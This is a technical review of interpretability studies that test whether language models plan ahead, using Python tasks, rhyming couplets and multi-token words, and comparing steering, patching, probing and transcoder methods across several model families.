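In all these tasks, the researcher knows in advance which word the model might plan for. Nainani and colleagues developed a procedure that searches for plans in any text the model has written. Testing every feature would be impractical. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, and with 16,384 features per layer and 100 tokens of text there are about 43 million combinations. The procedure narrows these down in five steps:

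1. Find the features that contribute most to the next token. Keep the smallest set that recovers at least 60% of the model's prediction when all other features are zero. This leaves 20,000 to 30,000 combinations.
2. Use the unembedding matrix to see which tokens each feature promotes. Keep a feature if one of its top tokens appears later in the output, and group features that promote the same later token from the same layer and position.
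3. Subtract each group from the hidden state at several strengths and let the model write again. The group passes if the new output meets their definition of planning, which requires changes before the later token as well as its removal.
4. Work backwards through the text to find the earliest position at which a successful group has this effect.
5. Check the remaining features just before the model writes the later token. If a feature affects the token only there, label it as improvisation.

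Nainani and colleagues don't assign a label if steering produces nonsense. They also don't assign one if the later token is already in the prompt, because the model may only be copying it.

They applied the procedure to 60 short Python tasks that the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B had solved. The model planned on 13 and improvised on 11, and the other 36 got neither label. It sometimes switched between planning and improvising from one token to the next, and they found no clear rule for when it did each. The base model solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones, so planning may have been more common on harder tasks.

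One task was to form the largest possible number from a list of digits. The tuned model began its program with "digits.sort()". Just before it wrote "digits", a group of features already promoted "sort". When Nainani and colleagues suppressed these features, the program began with "max_num", never sorted the list and failed its tests. This is much like the article task, since the model writes "digits" to sort them next.

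Nainani and colleagues' tetrahedral-number example is less convincing. They trace the plan for the "2" in n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6 back to the word "find" in "Write a function to find the nth tetrahedral number". Because of masking, the model's computation at "find" can't use the later word "tetrahedral". The feature there therefore can't be a plan for this formula, even though suppressing it changed the program. They report no control with random features, so some of their other results could also come from disrupting the model generally rather than from removing a plan.

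Nainani and colleagues also ran the procedure on the couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". Gemma 2 2B continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Features promoting "habit" had an effect only at the last step, where features for sounds such as "et" combined with others for compulsion, such as "must". They conclude that the model improvised the rhyme, whereas earlier work had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku planned it. However, their procedure counts a feature only if it promotes the exact word that appears later, so it would miss a plan that specified only the sound at the end of the line.

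## Rhyming couplets: changing the planned word and watching the line

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024, planned its rhyme. Several groups have since used couplets to look for planning over a whole line. The first line of a couplet fixes the sound on which the second should end, but the model can choose the final word and the rest of that line.

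### The carrot couplet

The prompt was "A rhyming couplet:" followed by "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". Choosing the most likely token at each step, Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

To find out how the model arrived at "rabbit", Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, each of which can contribute to the feed-forward outputs of several later layers. They traced the connections between features backwards from "rabbit". They expected to find the kind of last-step improvisation that Nainani and colleagues later found in Gemma 2 2B.

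Important features were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features at "it" activated features for the sounds "eet", "it" and "et". The sound features in turn activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", which later helped to produce the last word of the line.

A graph of this kind describes a copy of the model in which transcoder features replace the feed-forward networks, so it is only a hypothesis about the model itself. Lindsey and colleagues tested the hypothesis in the real model. At the line break, they suppressed the features for the planned words and for the rhyme, and added features for other words and rhymes. These changes strongly affected the probability of the last word.

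The words before the rhyme also changed. The "rabbit" features had helped produce "like" by activating features for comparisons. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote words that suited "habit" instead. Maar and colleagues quote one of these lines, "His hunger was a powerful habit".

This is good evidence of both forward and backward planning. It also avoids the problem with the model that only counts in twos, where an edit meant to change a later number may actually change the current one. "Rabbit" and "habit" both rhyme with "grab it", so suppressing "rabbit" can't have worked by changing the sound the model was trying to match. It might still have worked by making the model less likely to write about animals. That would remove both "like a starving" and "rabbit", even if the model had not planned where in the line "rabbit" would go.

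### Adding a word that doesn't belong

Another experiment makes this explanation less likely. In a different poem, Lindsey and colleagues had found a feature that responds to the word "green" in many contexts, and even to misspellings of it. They added this feature to the carrot couplet while suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features, at one position at a time. This affected the last word only when they did it at the line break.

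Adding "green" is the most informative test here, because the "rabbit" and "habit" features were not active at the other positions anyway. If adding "green" only made the model more inclined to mention the colour, adding it elsewhere in the line should have had some effect too. The model seems to treat a word represented at the line break as the word to end the line on.

Lindsey and colleagues then added either "green" or "rabbit" at the planning position in a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended the line with the added word in 70% of cases, even though it usually didn't rhyme. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

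In that line, "meadow's verdant" prepares for "green". Other examples show little preparation, such as a poem about a bot named Claude that continued with "who tried to be helpful and green", where almost any adjective could have followed "helpful and". Lindsey and colleagues did not report how often the new wording made the added word more likely, so the 70% measures control over the ending, not backward planning. One of the lines they show for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare", which suggests that the feature partly represents the animal as well as the word.

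Haiku can evidently plan a rhyme, but the experiment doesn't show how often it does so when nobody interferes. Lindsey and colleagues report finding features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that, in the other half, the transcoder may have no feature for the planned word, or the model may not always plan. They also say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of all the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are the successful ones.

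Anthropic has not released Haiku's weights, so outside researchers can't repeat the experiment. Using the natural language autoencoders described earlier, Anthropic also made the same model end the carrot couplet on "mouse" by replacing the hidden state at the line break. This is a partial check with a different method, but both results come from Anthropic.

### Steering from one rhyme to another

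Maar and colleagues also used their steering method on couplets, steering between rhyme families instead of searching for individual words. A rhyme family is a set of words that rhyme with each other, such as the "-ing" family, which contains "king" and "ring".

The researchers chose ten rhyme families and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines for each. They used 85 lines per family to compute the steering vectors and kept 20 for testing. As in their question experiments, each steering vector was a scaled difference between two average hidden states, in this case the average for first lines ending in family B minus the average for those ending in family A. They added the vector while the model read a new first line from family A, either at the last word or at the line break after it, using the layer and position that worked best for each model and pair. Each model wrote 50 second lines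 for each of the 20 test lines, which gave 1,000 couplets per pair. They tested 20 pairs on the same 23 models as before.

Larger models rhymed more consistently than smaller ones, and instruction-tuned models more consistently than their base versions. With steering, most models ended the second line with a word from rhyme family B about as often as they rhymed correctly without steering. The steered rate was substantially lower only for the two models weakest at rhyming, the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B.

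In one example, Gemma 2 9B followed the line "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick" with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". A vector that pointed towards "-ain" changed its preferred ending to "sun and rain".

Maar and colleagues also tried a vector made from two sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma 2 9B, one for words like "deep" and one for words like "night". With a first line ending in "weep", the vector led the model to produce the "-ight" rhyme in 832 of 1,000 attempts. The result doesn't depend on averaging hidden states, though this test used only one first line.

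### Changing the plan or changing the first line

These rates show that the model uses whatever the vector changed, but not that the vector changed a plan. If the first line ends in "brick" and a researcher moves the hidden state at "brick" towards the average for words like "pain" and "rain", the model may continue as if the line had ended in one of those words. It would produce the new rhyme even if it chose the last word of the second line only on reaching it, because any model that rhymes has to use the sound of the first line.

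The positions and layers where steering worked best give some support to this explanation. Steering at the last word worked in all 23 models, typically in the lower layers, where the hidden state still mostly represents the word itself. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Ma and Rui likewise found, using activation patching, that most open models keep using the last word of the first line while they write the second.

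Maar and colleagues consider a narrower version of the objection. If all the words in a family ended in the same token, the steering vector might simply replace one token with another. But most rhyming words are single tokens in their models, and the results hardly changed when they used only test lines whose last word was a single token in every model. This shows that the vector represents something more general than one token, though it could still represent the sound of the word the model has just read.

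The line break has no sound, so steering there is better evidence that the model has prepared something for the next line. But it may have prepared only "rhyme with -ain" and not a particular word. In Haiku, the features at the line break stood for particular words.

In a smaller experiment, Maar and colleagues tested whether models plan a particular word. They tried to steer Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B toward either "night" or "light" after the line "The forest path seemed to shrink quite tight". Both words rhyme with "tight", so steering could not work by changing the rhyme sound. Steering at the line break changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B, a smaller effect than steering between rhyme families.

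Maar and colleagues suggest that planning for a specific word may emerge only in larger models. The results for Haiku would fit that, but they are weak evidence. Maar and colleagues computed the vectors from the few first lines that led to the intended word at least 80% of the time, and tested them on one line. Two words as close as "night" and "light" may also be harder to separate than "rabbit" and "habit".

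### Finishing the line without the poem

The objection about the last word applies only to forward planning. Whether the model chooses its earlier words to lead up to the rhyme is a separate question, which Maar and colleagues tested with a method they call regeneration. They removed the last word from second lines the model had written, then gave it each shortened line without the first line. The model had to supply the missing word without any sign that it was completing a rhyme.

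For example, Gemma 2 9B followed "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In the regeneration test, the model would see only "Soaring above bathed in a golden". If it adds "light" or another word that rhymes with it, the words before the rhyme must have helped produce it, since nothing else in the prompt points towards "-ight".

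To estimate how often words from a family would appear by chance, Maar and colleagues counted how often the regenerated words belonged to one of the other families. All the models supplied words from the right family more often than this. On lines written under steering, the models supplied a word from the new family about as often as they had supplied one from the right family without steering. Maar and colleagues conclude that all the models, including those with only a billion parameters, plan backwards as well as forwards.

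The test rightly measures whether the wording makes the rhyme more likely, but a shared topic could produce the same result. The "-ight" family includes "night", "light" and "bright", and a first line that ends in one of these words is probably about the moon or the dark. The second line will probably continue the scene, which makes "night" a likely last word even if the model never planned a rhyme. A steering vector averaged over 85 such lines may add the same imagery to a poem about something else.

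If topic were the whole explanation, regeneration should fail for rhyme families whose words are not closely related in meaning, such as "-ip". In Gemma 3 27B, each family's rate was similar with and without steering. This result fits both explanations, because steering could reproduce a family's usual topics along with its sound.

Maar and colleagues also measured how soon steering affects the line. They compared the model's next-token probabilities at each token of the same text, with and without the steering vector. In an example from Gemma 3 27B, the second line began with "Now". The most likely next word was "it" without steering and "all" with steering towards "-ight", although the overall probabilities were still similar. A large difference appeared only later, at a comma. Larger and instruction-tuned models generally showed more such differences, but how early the first one appeared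 depended much less on size.

An early difference means that the rhyme influences the wording from early on. Only the regeneration test measures whether the new wording makes the rhyme easier to reach.

### Couplets in Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen reached a more sceptical conclusion about the Qwen-3 models. They had the 32-billion-parameter version write 985 first lines on 43 topics, and each model then added a second line. They counted a rhyme as correct if the vowel and final consonants matched in a pronouncing dictionary. After "Two hearts entwined where vows take root," the 14B model wrote a rhyming line, "A love that grows in tender fruit," while the smallest model wrote "And where the stars are born, they sing," which does not rhyme.

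The 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% if a matching vowel counted as a rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen concluded from the feature circuits that the larger models usually begin the second line with little planning. Near the end of the line, they retrieve the rhyme from the end of the first line and then choose a word to fit.

To test for planning directly, Hanna and Ameisen looked for features that represent a rhyme sound. They selected features that respond mostly to short tokens with the same opening vowel or the same final consonant. At the end of the first line, they multiplied the activity of these features by −3 and added the rhyme features from another couplet at seven times their normal activity.

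With this steering, the 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases, or 60% if only the vowel had to match. Hanna and Ameisen count this as moderate forward planning, because the models rhymed only about 60% of the time without steering. But they steered only couplets that the model had rhymed correctly, so its rate without steering on those couplets was close to 100%. Their rule for finding rhyme features missed many of them, which may explain part of the shortfall. The objection about the last word also applies here, because they steered at the end of the first line.

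Steering also changed words earlier in the line. Hanna and Ameisen counted how many tokens the steered line shared with the original before the two diverged. In the 8B and 14B models, the steered line diverged from the original sooner than an unsteered line sampled with some randomness did. In the two smallest models, steering made no more difference than randomness did.

They then asked whether the changed words helped the model reach the new rhyme. They removed the last word from both the original second line and the steered one, and had the model complete each. They did this once with steering towards the new rhyme and once without steering:

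| Second line, without its last word | Steering while the model completes it | Rhyme counted as correct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Towards the new rhyme | New | About the same as in the next row |
| Written under steering | Towards the new rhyme | New | About the same as in the row above |
| Original | None | Original | Close to 100% |
| Written under steering | None | Original | Close to 60% |

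The first two rows show the main result. If steering had led the model to choose wording that set up the new rhyme, the model should have reached that rhyme more often from the steered line than from the original one. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models do little backward planning in couplets, though the 8B and 14B models showed a slight trend in the expected direction.

Hanna and Ameisen chose couplets with successful rhymes, which guarantees a high score in the third row. They therefore give little weight to the last two rows as evidence that the original wording prepared better for the original rhyme.

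### Why the two tests disagree

Maar and colleagues also tested Qwen-3 models, which passed the regeneration test like the others, so a difference between model families can't fully explain the opposite conclusions. The conclusions more likely differ because the two tests give the model different information when it fills in the last word.

Maar and colleagues remove the first line, but Hanna and Ameisen appear to keep it, since they steer the model at the end of that line. The last row of the table also suggests that they keep it, because a model given only the steered second line would be unlikely to produce the original rhyme 60% of the time.

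This matters because the first line and the steering already determine which sound the model should use. In the couplet about the brick house, steering towards "-ain" changes the second line from "And stood for years, enduring every" to "And stood for years, enduring sun and". A model that has to rhyme with "pain" could complete the steered version with "rain" and the original with "strain". It would then succeed equally often with both, and Hanna and Ameisen's test would find no backward planning. With the first line and the steering removed, the model would probably still write "rain" after "sun and", but it would no longer write "strain" after "every". The regeneration test would then find backward planning in the same couplet.

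The regeneration test therefore measures whether the wording alone makes the rhyme more likely, while Hanna and Ameisen test whether the wording still helps once the model represents the rhyme. The regeneration test is closer to both groups' definitions of backward planning, neither of which requires the model to fail with different wording.

Hanna and Ameisen's result still matters. Their steering produced the new rhyme less than half the time, so better wording could have raised the rate considerably. If most steered lines had led as clearly to the new rhyme as "sun and" leads to "rain", a difference should have appeared. One possible reason it didn't is that the average includes the many lines in which steering failed. Those lines had no new rhyme to lead up to, so including them would hide some of the effect in the others.

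Maar and colleagues set a low bar, since a model passes if it regenerates the right family more often than chance. A minority of well-prepared lines could be enough for that. Both results would then be correct, because the models would prepare for the rhyme in some lines but in most lines write something that could end in many ways.

One way to settle this would be to run both groups' lines through a common measure, with the first line removed and no steering:

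gain = log P(new rhyme | steered wording) − log P(new rhyme | original wording)

Here P(new rhyme | …) is the total probability of all words in the new rhyme family. A positive average gain among the couplets where steering worked would support backward planning. To check whether topic explains the gain, one could compute the steering vectors for every family from first lines on the same subject, such as winter.

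It would also help to know which words produce the gain. In the steered couplets that Maar and colleagues chose for closer analysis, the steered ending usually differs from the original only in the last few words, such as "quite sick" instead of "in vain". If most of the gain came from such endings, the models would be preparing a short phrase rather than a whole line.

### Short phrases and prose

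Hanna and Ameisen found signs of this kind of short-range planning in Qwen-3 14B. Most of its couplet circuits had features for a rhyme sound, but some also had a feature that promoted a specific word before the model wrote it. In one couplet, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night".

The researchers tested such features outside poetry, in the openings of children's stories, where the model was unlikely to have a strong plan of its own. For each model, they used the ten words with the most such features and set those features to three, five or seven times their normal activity. They then checked whether the output contained the word, whether the text before the word was coherent, and whether the model had adapted that text to suit the word. A Claude model judged coherence, and the researchers judged adaptation on a sample of about 100 outputs per model.

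Some outputs met all three conditions. One story about a girl named Mia originally continued with "She saw a cat and started to follow it." Boosting the "night" features changed this to "She saw a cat in the night." Boosting "dream" often produced "recurring dream" or "American dream". Larger models produced the target word more often and adapted the text more often, but their output was no more coherent. Even in the 14B model, only 10% of outputs met all three conditions.

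That figure is not comparable to the much higher 70% for Haiku, because Lindsey and colleagues counted every line that ended on the added word, including ones like "helpful and green", which would probably fail the test for adaptation. Comparing the two would require applying the same three conditions to Haiku's lines.

The examples also differ in strength. "Recurring" is a good sign of preparation, because few nouns other than "dream" commonly follow it. "In the" is weak evidence that the model was preparing for "night", because "garden" or "house" could follow just as well. Hanna and Ameisen caution that the effect depends on the strength of steering and that only a small minority of couplets contain these features. Boosting a feature in a story also shows only what it can do, not whether it does the same in a poem. To test that, one could remove the "night" feature from the couplet that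 ends in "in the night". If the model still writes "in the" and then a different noun, it was not planning for "night" when it wrote those two words.

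## Where the planned rhyme is held and how it moves between positions

To rhyme with "She felt a sudden sense of fright," a model needs to use the sound of "fright" several tokens later, when it picks the last word of the next line. Attention heads at that later position can read the sound directly from the hidden state at "fright", or heads at the line break can copy it there first for later positions to read. In steering experiments, Claude 3.5 Haiku used the line break, while most open models responded strongly only to steering at the last word of the first line.

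### Probing couplets

Ma and Rui first looked for the rhyme with linear probes. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 1,200 couplets, removed the second lines, and let each model they studied write its own. They trained probes on 1,000 of the couplets to predict the last word of the model's line from the hidden state at one position and layer, and kept the other 200 for validation.

Probes at the line break did far better than probes on ordinary text. They also beat probes inside the second line, even though those positions are closer to the rhyme. So the models probably store the rhyme at the end of the first line and retrieve it from there when it is needed, rather than passing a readable copy from each position to the next.

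Ma and Rui measured how much more accurate the probes were at the line break than at the first token of the second line, using the layer where the difference was largest. In Gemma 3, the difference rose from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter model. In Qwen3 and Llama 3, the 95% intervals for the difference included zero for every model up to 8 billion parameters, but the largest model in each family showed a clear difference. Because the validation set was small, choosing the best layer inflates all these figures somewhat, but this probably doesn't explain the steady rise in Gemma 3.

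### Why the rhyme can be readable but unused

If a head at the line break attends to "fright", the hidden state there will contain traces of "fright" whether or not any later position reads them. Training is unlikely to remove these traces if they are harmless, and could even produce them as a side effect of the circuit sharing that Rofin and colleagues describe.

A probe can predict the next rhyme word from a copy of the earlier one. From 1,000 couplets, it can learn that a line ending in "fright" or "bright" usually leads to one ending in "night" or "light". It would then return "night" at the line break even if the model had not yet chosen a word. Comparing couplets with ordinary text doesn't rule this out, because ordinary text has no earlier rhyme word for the probe to use.

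A fair baseline should therefore have access to the first rhyme word. One could train the same kind of classifier on the embedding of "fright" alone and measure how much the hidden state at the line break adds. Ma and Rui's probes at the last word come close to this, because the hidden state there contains little besides the word itself in the earliest layers. Those probes also did well and peaked early, so much of the accuracy at the line break could come from a copy of that word. To test whether the hidden state at the line break holds more than this, one could collect first lines that end in the same word but lead the model to different rhymes, and check whether the probe can tell them apart.

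Ma and Rui acknowledge that the line break may hold only a passive copy of the planned rhyme. They used activation patching to test whether the model uses that copy.

### Patching the last word and the line break

Ma and Rui wrote five pairs of prompts that differ only in the last word of the first line: "fright" and "fear", "doom" and "dread", "grief" and "pain", "bliss" and "joy", and "dark" and "night". They ran a model on one prompt, replaced the hidden state at one position with the one from the other prompt, and counted how often the second line rhymed with the other prompt's word. For example, given "She felt a sudden sense of fright, and hoped that", the model normally ends the line with a word like "night". With the hidden state from the "fear" prompt, it wrote "someone would appear".

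The words in each pair are close in meaning, so the patch changes the sound but leaves the topic much the same. This avoids the problem with the regeneration test, where a shared topic could explain the result. However, the prompts already contain the opening words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", so the experiment can show where the model gets the rhyme but not whether it would have generated those opening words to fit the rhyme.

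Ma and Rui sampled 20 completions per pair at each layer and position. In Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, patching the last word worked well in the early layers, but its effect dropped sharply around layer 30. Patching the line break began to work at the same depth, and its effect peaked at layer 33, where 63% of the lines ended with the new rhyme (95% interval 48 to 78). In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, patching the last word worked across the layers, and patching the line break had almost no effect at any layer.

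Patching every layer at one position gave the same picture:

| Model | New rhyme after patching the last word | New rhyme after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

The 7% for Qwen3 14B is probably noise, because Qwen3 0.6B also reached 7% at the line break, even though patching the last word changed its rhyme in only 1% of lines.

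In the largest Qwen and Llama models, probes can decode the rhyme from the hidden states at the line break, but replacing those states almost never changes the rhyme. This is strong evidence that a probe can succeed by detecting information the model doesn't rely on.

The near-zero rates from patching the line break show that it can't override the last word in these models, but it might still contribute when the two agree. Patching the line break creates a conflict, because it now points to "fear" while the last word is still "fright". A model could read both positions and follow the last word when they disagree. Patching the last word in an early layer creates no such conflict, because the line break then copies from the changed state.

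To check that the patch did more than disrupt the model, Ma and Rui replaced the hidden state with zeros or with one from an unrelated sentence about the weather. Both replacements produced the new rhyme occasionally at most. They ran these controls only at the last word, so the results are weaker evidence about the line break. A better control for the line break is the comma, which Gemma's tokenizer separates from it. Patching the comma had almost no effect.

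Five pairs is a very small sample. Because the 20 completions for each pair are not independent, Ma and Rui calculated their intervals by resampling whole pairs. At layer 33, the rate ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs, and other rhymes could fall outside that range. Ma and Rui therefore repeated the comparison with steering vectors computed from 1,000 first lines in ten rhyme families. Steering at the line break in layers 30 to 40 of Gemma 3 27B produced the intended rhyme in 85% to 95% of lines, but it still had no clear effect in the large Qwen and Llama models. So the move to the line break is better established than the exact figure of 63%.

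### Five heads that copy the rhyme

Only attention can move information from the last word to the line break, so Ma and Rui looked for the attention heads responsible in Gemma 3 27B. Replacing the output of one head at a time had no measurable effect. They then ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly they attend from the line break to the last word, and replaced the outputs of several at once. The top three heads place 95% to 99% of their attention on the last word, but replacing all three barely changed the rhyme, possibly because the other heads still supplied enough of the old sound to outweigh them. When the top five were replaced, the new rhyme appeared in 46% of lines.

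Those head outputs came from a full run on the other prompt, so they could contain information from more than one earlier position. Ma and Rui isolated the route from the last word with a method called path patching:

1. Run the model on the "fright" prompt with only the hidden state at "fright" replaced by the one from "fear", and save what the chosen heads write at the line break.
2. Run the model on the unchanged "fright" prompt, and insert only those saved outputs at the line break.

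If the second line now rhymes with "fear", the information must have passed from the last word through these heads to the line break, and from there to the later words. With the same five heads, the rhyme changed in 57% of lines, which is 90% of the effect of replacing the whole hidden state. Random sets of heads and a control set based on the comma had no effect.

All five heads are in layers 28 and 30. Patching the last word stops working at the same depth, because by then the heads have already copied the sound.

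The number five is somewhat uncertain because Ma and Rui tried sets of different sizes on the same five prompt pairs, and five heads happened to score highest. Sets of five to nine heads scored between 44% and 57%, and larger sets did worse, with 32% for fifteen. Other heads might also be able to carry the rhyme. In an experiment on a different task, *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) found that one head carried as much of the measured effect as the whole hidden state, but two other heads each carried about half as much.

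It is also unclear what the five heads copy. They read from "fear", so they may copy only its sound to the line break, and the model may choose "appear" much later.

### How the second line reads the rhyme

Once the rhyme is at the line break, other heads have to move it to the position where the model is writing. Maar and colleagues traced this in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, where steering works almost as well at the line break as at the last word. They steered at the line break in layer 27 and looked for points in the second line where this strongly changed the next token. In the couplet about the brick house, for example, steering changes "every trick" to "sun and rain".

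They then turned the steering off, but gave two heads the outputs they had produced under steering. These were head 3 in layer 30 and head 15 in layer 31. Let D be the score of the first token of the steered ending minus that of the original ending. The share of the steering effect that the two heads recover is:

share = (D with the two heads replaced − D without steering) / (D with steering − D without steering)

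In the example above, D was −2.6 without steering, 5.48 with it and 4.61 with only the two heads replaced, so replacing the heads reproduced 89% of steering's effect on D. The shares for the other three couplets were 59%, 66% and 93%. In the couplet with 66%, D was negative even after the replacement, so the model still favoured its original wording. Maar and colleagues chose all four couplets because steering affected them strongly, so the typical share may be lower.

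The two heads attend almost only to the last word and the line break throughout the second line. But they substantially affect the next token only at certain points, usually near the end, which fits what Hanna and Ameisen found in Qwen-3. Feed-forward networks in layers 30 to 39 then turn the heads' output into specific words.

Maar and colleagues also tested whether Gemma 3 27B needs both positions by blocking attention to the last word, to the line break, or to both. The model rhymed poorly only when they blocked both, although its wording set up the rhyme best when neither was blocked.

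This can be reconciled with Ma and Rui's finding that the rhyme moves to the line break in the same model, because blocking a position removes one source of the rhyme, while patching makes the two sources carry different rhymes. Gemma 3 27B seems to use the line break when the two differ in the later layers, and the last word when the line break is unavailable. Ma and Rui's term for the move, "handoff", is therefore slightly misleading, since the last word remains usable.

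Maar and colleagues also examined the sparse-autoencoder feature for "-ight" that they had used for steering, in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. In a sample of 100 couplets with "-ight" rhymes, the feature was regularly active at the line break after the first line, but not at the one after the second.

Both line breaks follow an "-ight" word, so if heads at every line break copied the word before it, the feature should be active at both. Instead, Gemma 2 9B seems to copy the sound only when another rhyme is due. Maar and colleagues found a similar feature in layer 25 of Llama 3.1 8B, but it was no more active at the line break than on words from another rhyme family. Steering at the line break doesn't work in that model either. The comparison uses only one hand-picked feature per model, and Maar and colleagues did not test whether removing the feature from Gemma 2 9B stops the model from rhyming.

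### The "prolepsis" study

In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (April 2026), Jacopin argued that methods that work on whole hidden states can't detect planning. He or she uses "prolepsis" for a pattern in which a model commits to an outcome early, attention heads sustain the commitment, and no later layer corrects it. The study covers two small base models, Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) and Llama 3.2 1B (16 layers).

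Gemma 2 2B did not rhyme when given a single line, so Jacopin used four-line poems that stop just before the final rhyme. One ends "She wandered in the dark about, / And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed transcoder features for "-out" words and added one for "around", intervening at one position at a time. The probability of "around" rose to 0.457 when the intervention was at the last position, but stayed near 0.00000005 when it was at any other.

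The next token after that last position is the rhyme word itself, so there is nothing left to plan. Jacopin originally called this position the planning site, but acknowledged the problem in a July 2026 correction and added that the line break has no effect in these models.

Jacopin's evidence on attention heads has a related problem, because it doesn't show that the heads carry a rhyme to the output. Jacopin applied the same intervention at "about" in Gemma 2 2B and measured each head's attention to that word from the end of the prompt. Head 5 in layer 21 changed the most, with its weight falling from 0.316 to 0.270, while heads in layers 20 and 17 attended slightly more. The heads respond to the added features, but the intervention at "about" had no effect on the probability of "around". Ma and Rui, and Maar and colleagues, replaced the heads' outputs and saw the model's output change,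 which is much better evidence. In Llama 3.2 1B, the leading head also differed from prompt to prompt.

To test whether later layers could reverse the commitment, Jacopin added a competing feature for "back" in layers 23 to 25. "Around" remained far more likely. The attention of the head in layer 21 did not change, but it could not have, because layer 21 runs before layer 23. The intervention for "around" also stayed in place through layers 23 to 25, so the experiment did not test whether the model would drop "around" without it.

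Jacopin based the claim about hidden states on six methods that failed to change the rhyme in Gemma 2 2B. Four inject transcoder features and differ from the successful method mainly in how they select those features, so their failure is weak evidence about methods that don't use transcoders. The other two, activation patching and steering with average differences, have both worked in other studies. Ma and Rui's patches at the last word produced the new rhyme in 59% of lines even in the 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Maar and colleagues' steering at the last word worked in all 23 of their models.

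Jacopin's own diagnosis explains part of the failure. The six methods counted as successful only if the target became the most likely next token, whereas transcoder steering counted as successful if the target's probability rose at all. Most of the six also added a new rhyme without suppressing the old one, but this can't explain why patching failed, since it replaces the old state. Results also depend on position and layer: in Gemma 3 27B, patching the line break fails in the early layers and patching the last word fails in the later ones, so a single failed attempt is weak evidence. The July correction limits the claim to the six methods tested.

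Most of the successful results come from changes made at the last word, so they are open to the earlier objection that the change only alters what the model has to rhyme with. In Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, the same methods work at the line break, so the objection doesn't apply to those models.

In a September follow-up, *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) used patching to test whether the hidden states at the line break determine the rhyme. The test took pairs of poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line and replaced one poem's hidden states at the line break, in every layer of Gemma 2 2B, with those from the other poem. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch. The experiment was large enough to detect a rate of 1.4%. The two poems' hidden states did differ at the line break, so they carried information about the last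 word, but the model did not use it for the rhyme. Ma and Rui found the same gap between readable and used information in larger models.

When Jacopin steered Gemma 2 2B at the line break with the transcoder features for "around" and let it write the whole next line, the line began with "around" in 703 of 720 cases. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still rhymes with "about". In Haiku, by contrast, adding a word at the line break usually put it at the end of the line. In Gemma 2 2B, the added word acts as the next word to write, so the intervention doesn't change the rhyme.

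The follow-up also changes how to read the original transcoder result. Jacopin found that random features also had their largest effect at the last position of the prompt, though that effect was far smaller. An earlier report that some rhyme features were active at that position came from a software error. The "-out" and "around" features were not active there without intervention, so suppressing them removed nothing. The successful method had therefore added directions that promote or oppose certain words just before the model wrote one, and it had not revealed a plan either.

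A partial rerun of Maar and colleagues' steering is less informative. In Llama 3.2 3B, steering cut the share of correct rhymes from 60% to 30%. This shows that it disrupted the original rhyme, but not that it produced the intended one. The rerun also steered at a layer 80% of the way through the network, although steering at the last word usually works best in lower layers.

Jacopin suggests that small models may choose the rhyme only when they reach it, while larger ones may plan it at the line break. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma 2 9B uses the line break while Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 70B do not. Instruction tuning doesn't explain it either, since steering at the line break also works in the base versions of Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. The difference must come from pretraining or model design, and none of these studies identifies which.

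## Words and names that span several tokens

Most rhyme words are single tokens, so researchers could transfer a whole word by replacing the hidden state at one position. A name like "Space Needle" is harder to transfer because a tokenizer may split it into "Space", "Need" and "le". A researcher then has to find the position and layer where the model combines these tokens into a representation of the name.

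### Before the last token

At the token "Space" in "Space Needle", the model can at most predict the rest of the name. This prediction is easy after "In Seattle we went up the Space", and the hidden state may already represent the tower.

A name is easiest to forecast when it has appeared earlier in the text. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, studied this with words such as "waxwing", which consists of the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". Their prompts contained a series of random tokens, the word, the same series again, and then "w", so the next token should be "ax". They took the output of one attention head at the position before the second "w" and inserted it into a run in which "waxwing" had not appeared earlier.

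Some heads made "ax" more likely, even though the inserted output came from two positions before it. In all four models tested, the largest such effect for sequences of random tokens was at most a third as large. So the position before a name can hold more than the name's first piece. But the test measured only the second piece, so it doesn't show that the heads also carried "wing".

The same heads tend to attend to the end of the earlier word, which suggests that the model represents the whole word there. Removing these heads damaged translation but not word-for-word copying. Removing a different set of heads, which copy one token at a time, stopped the models from copying nonsense. With 32 of those heads removed, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to repeat. Models can evidently copy a word's meaning separately from its tokens.

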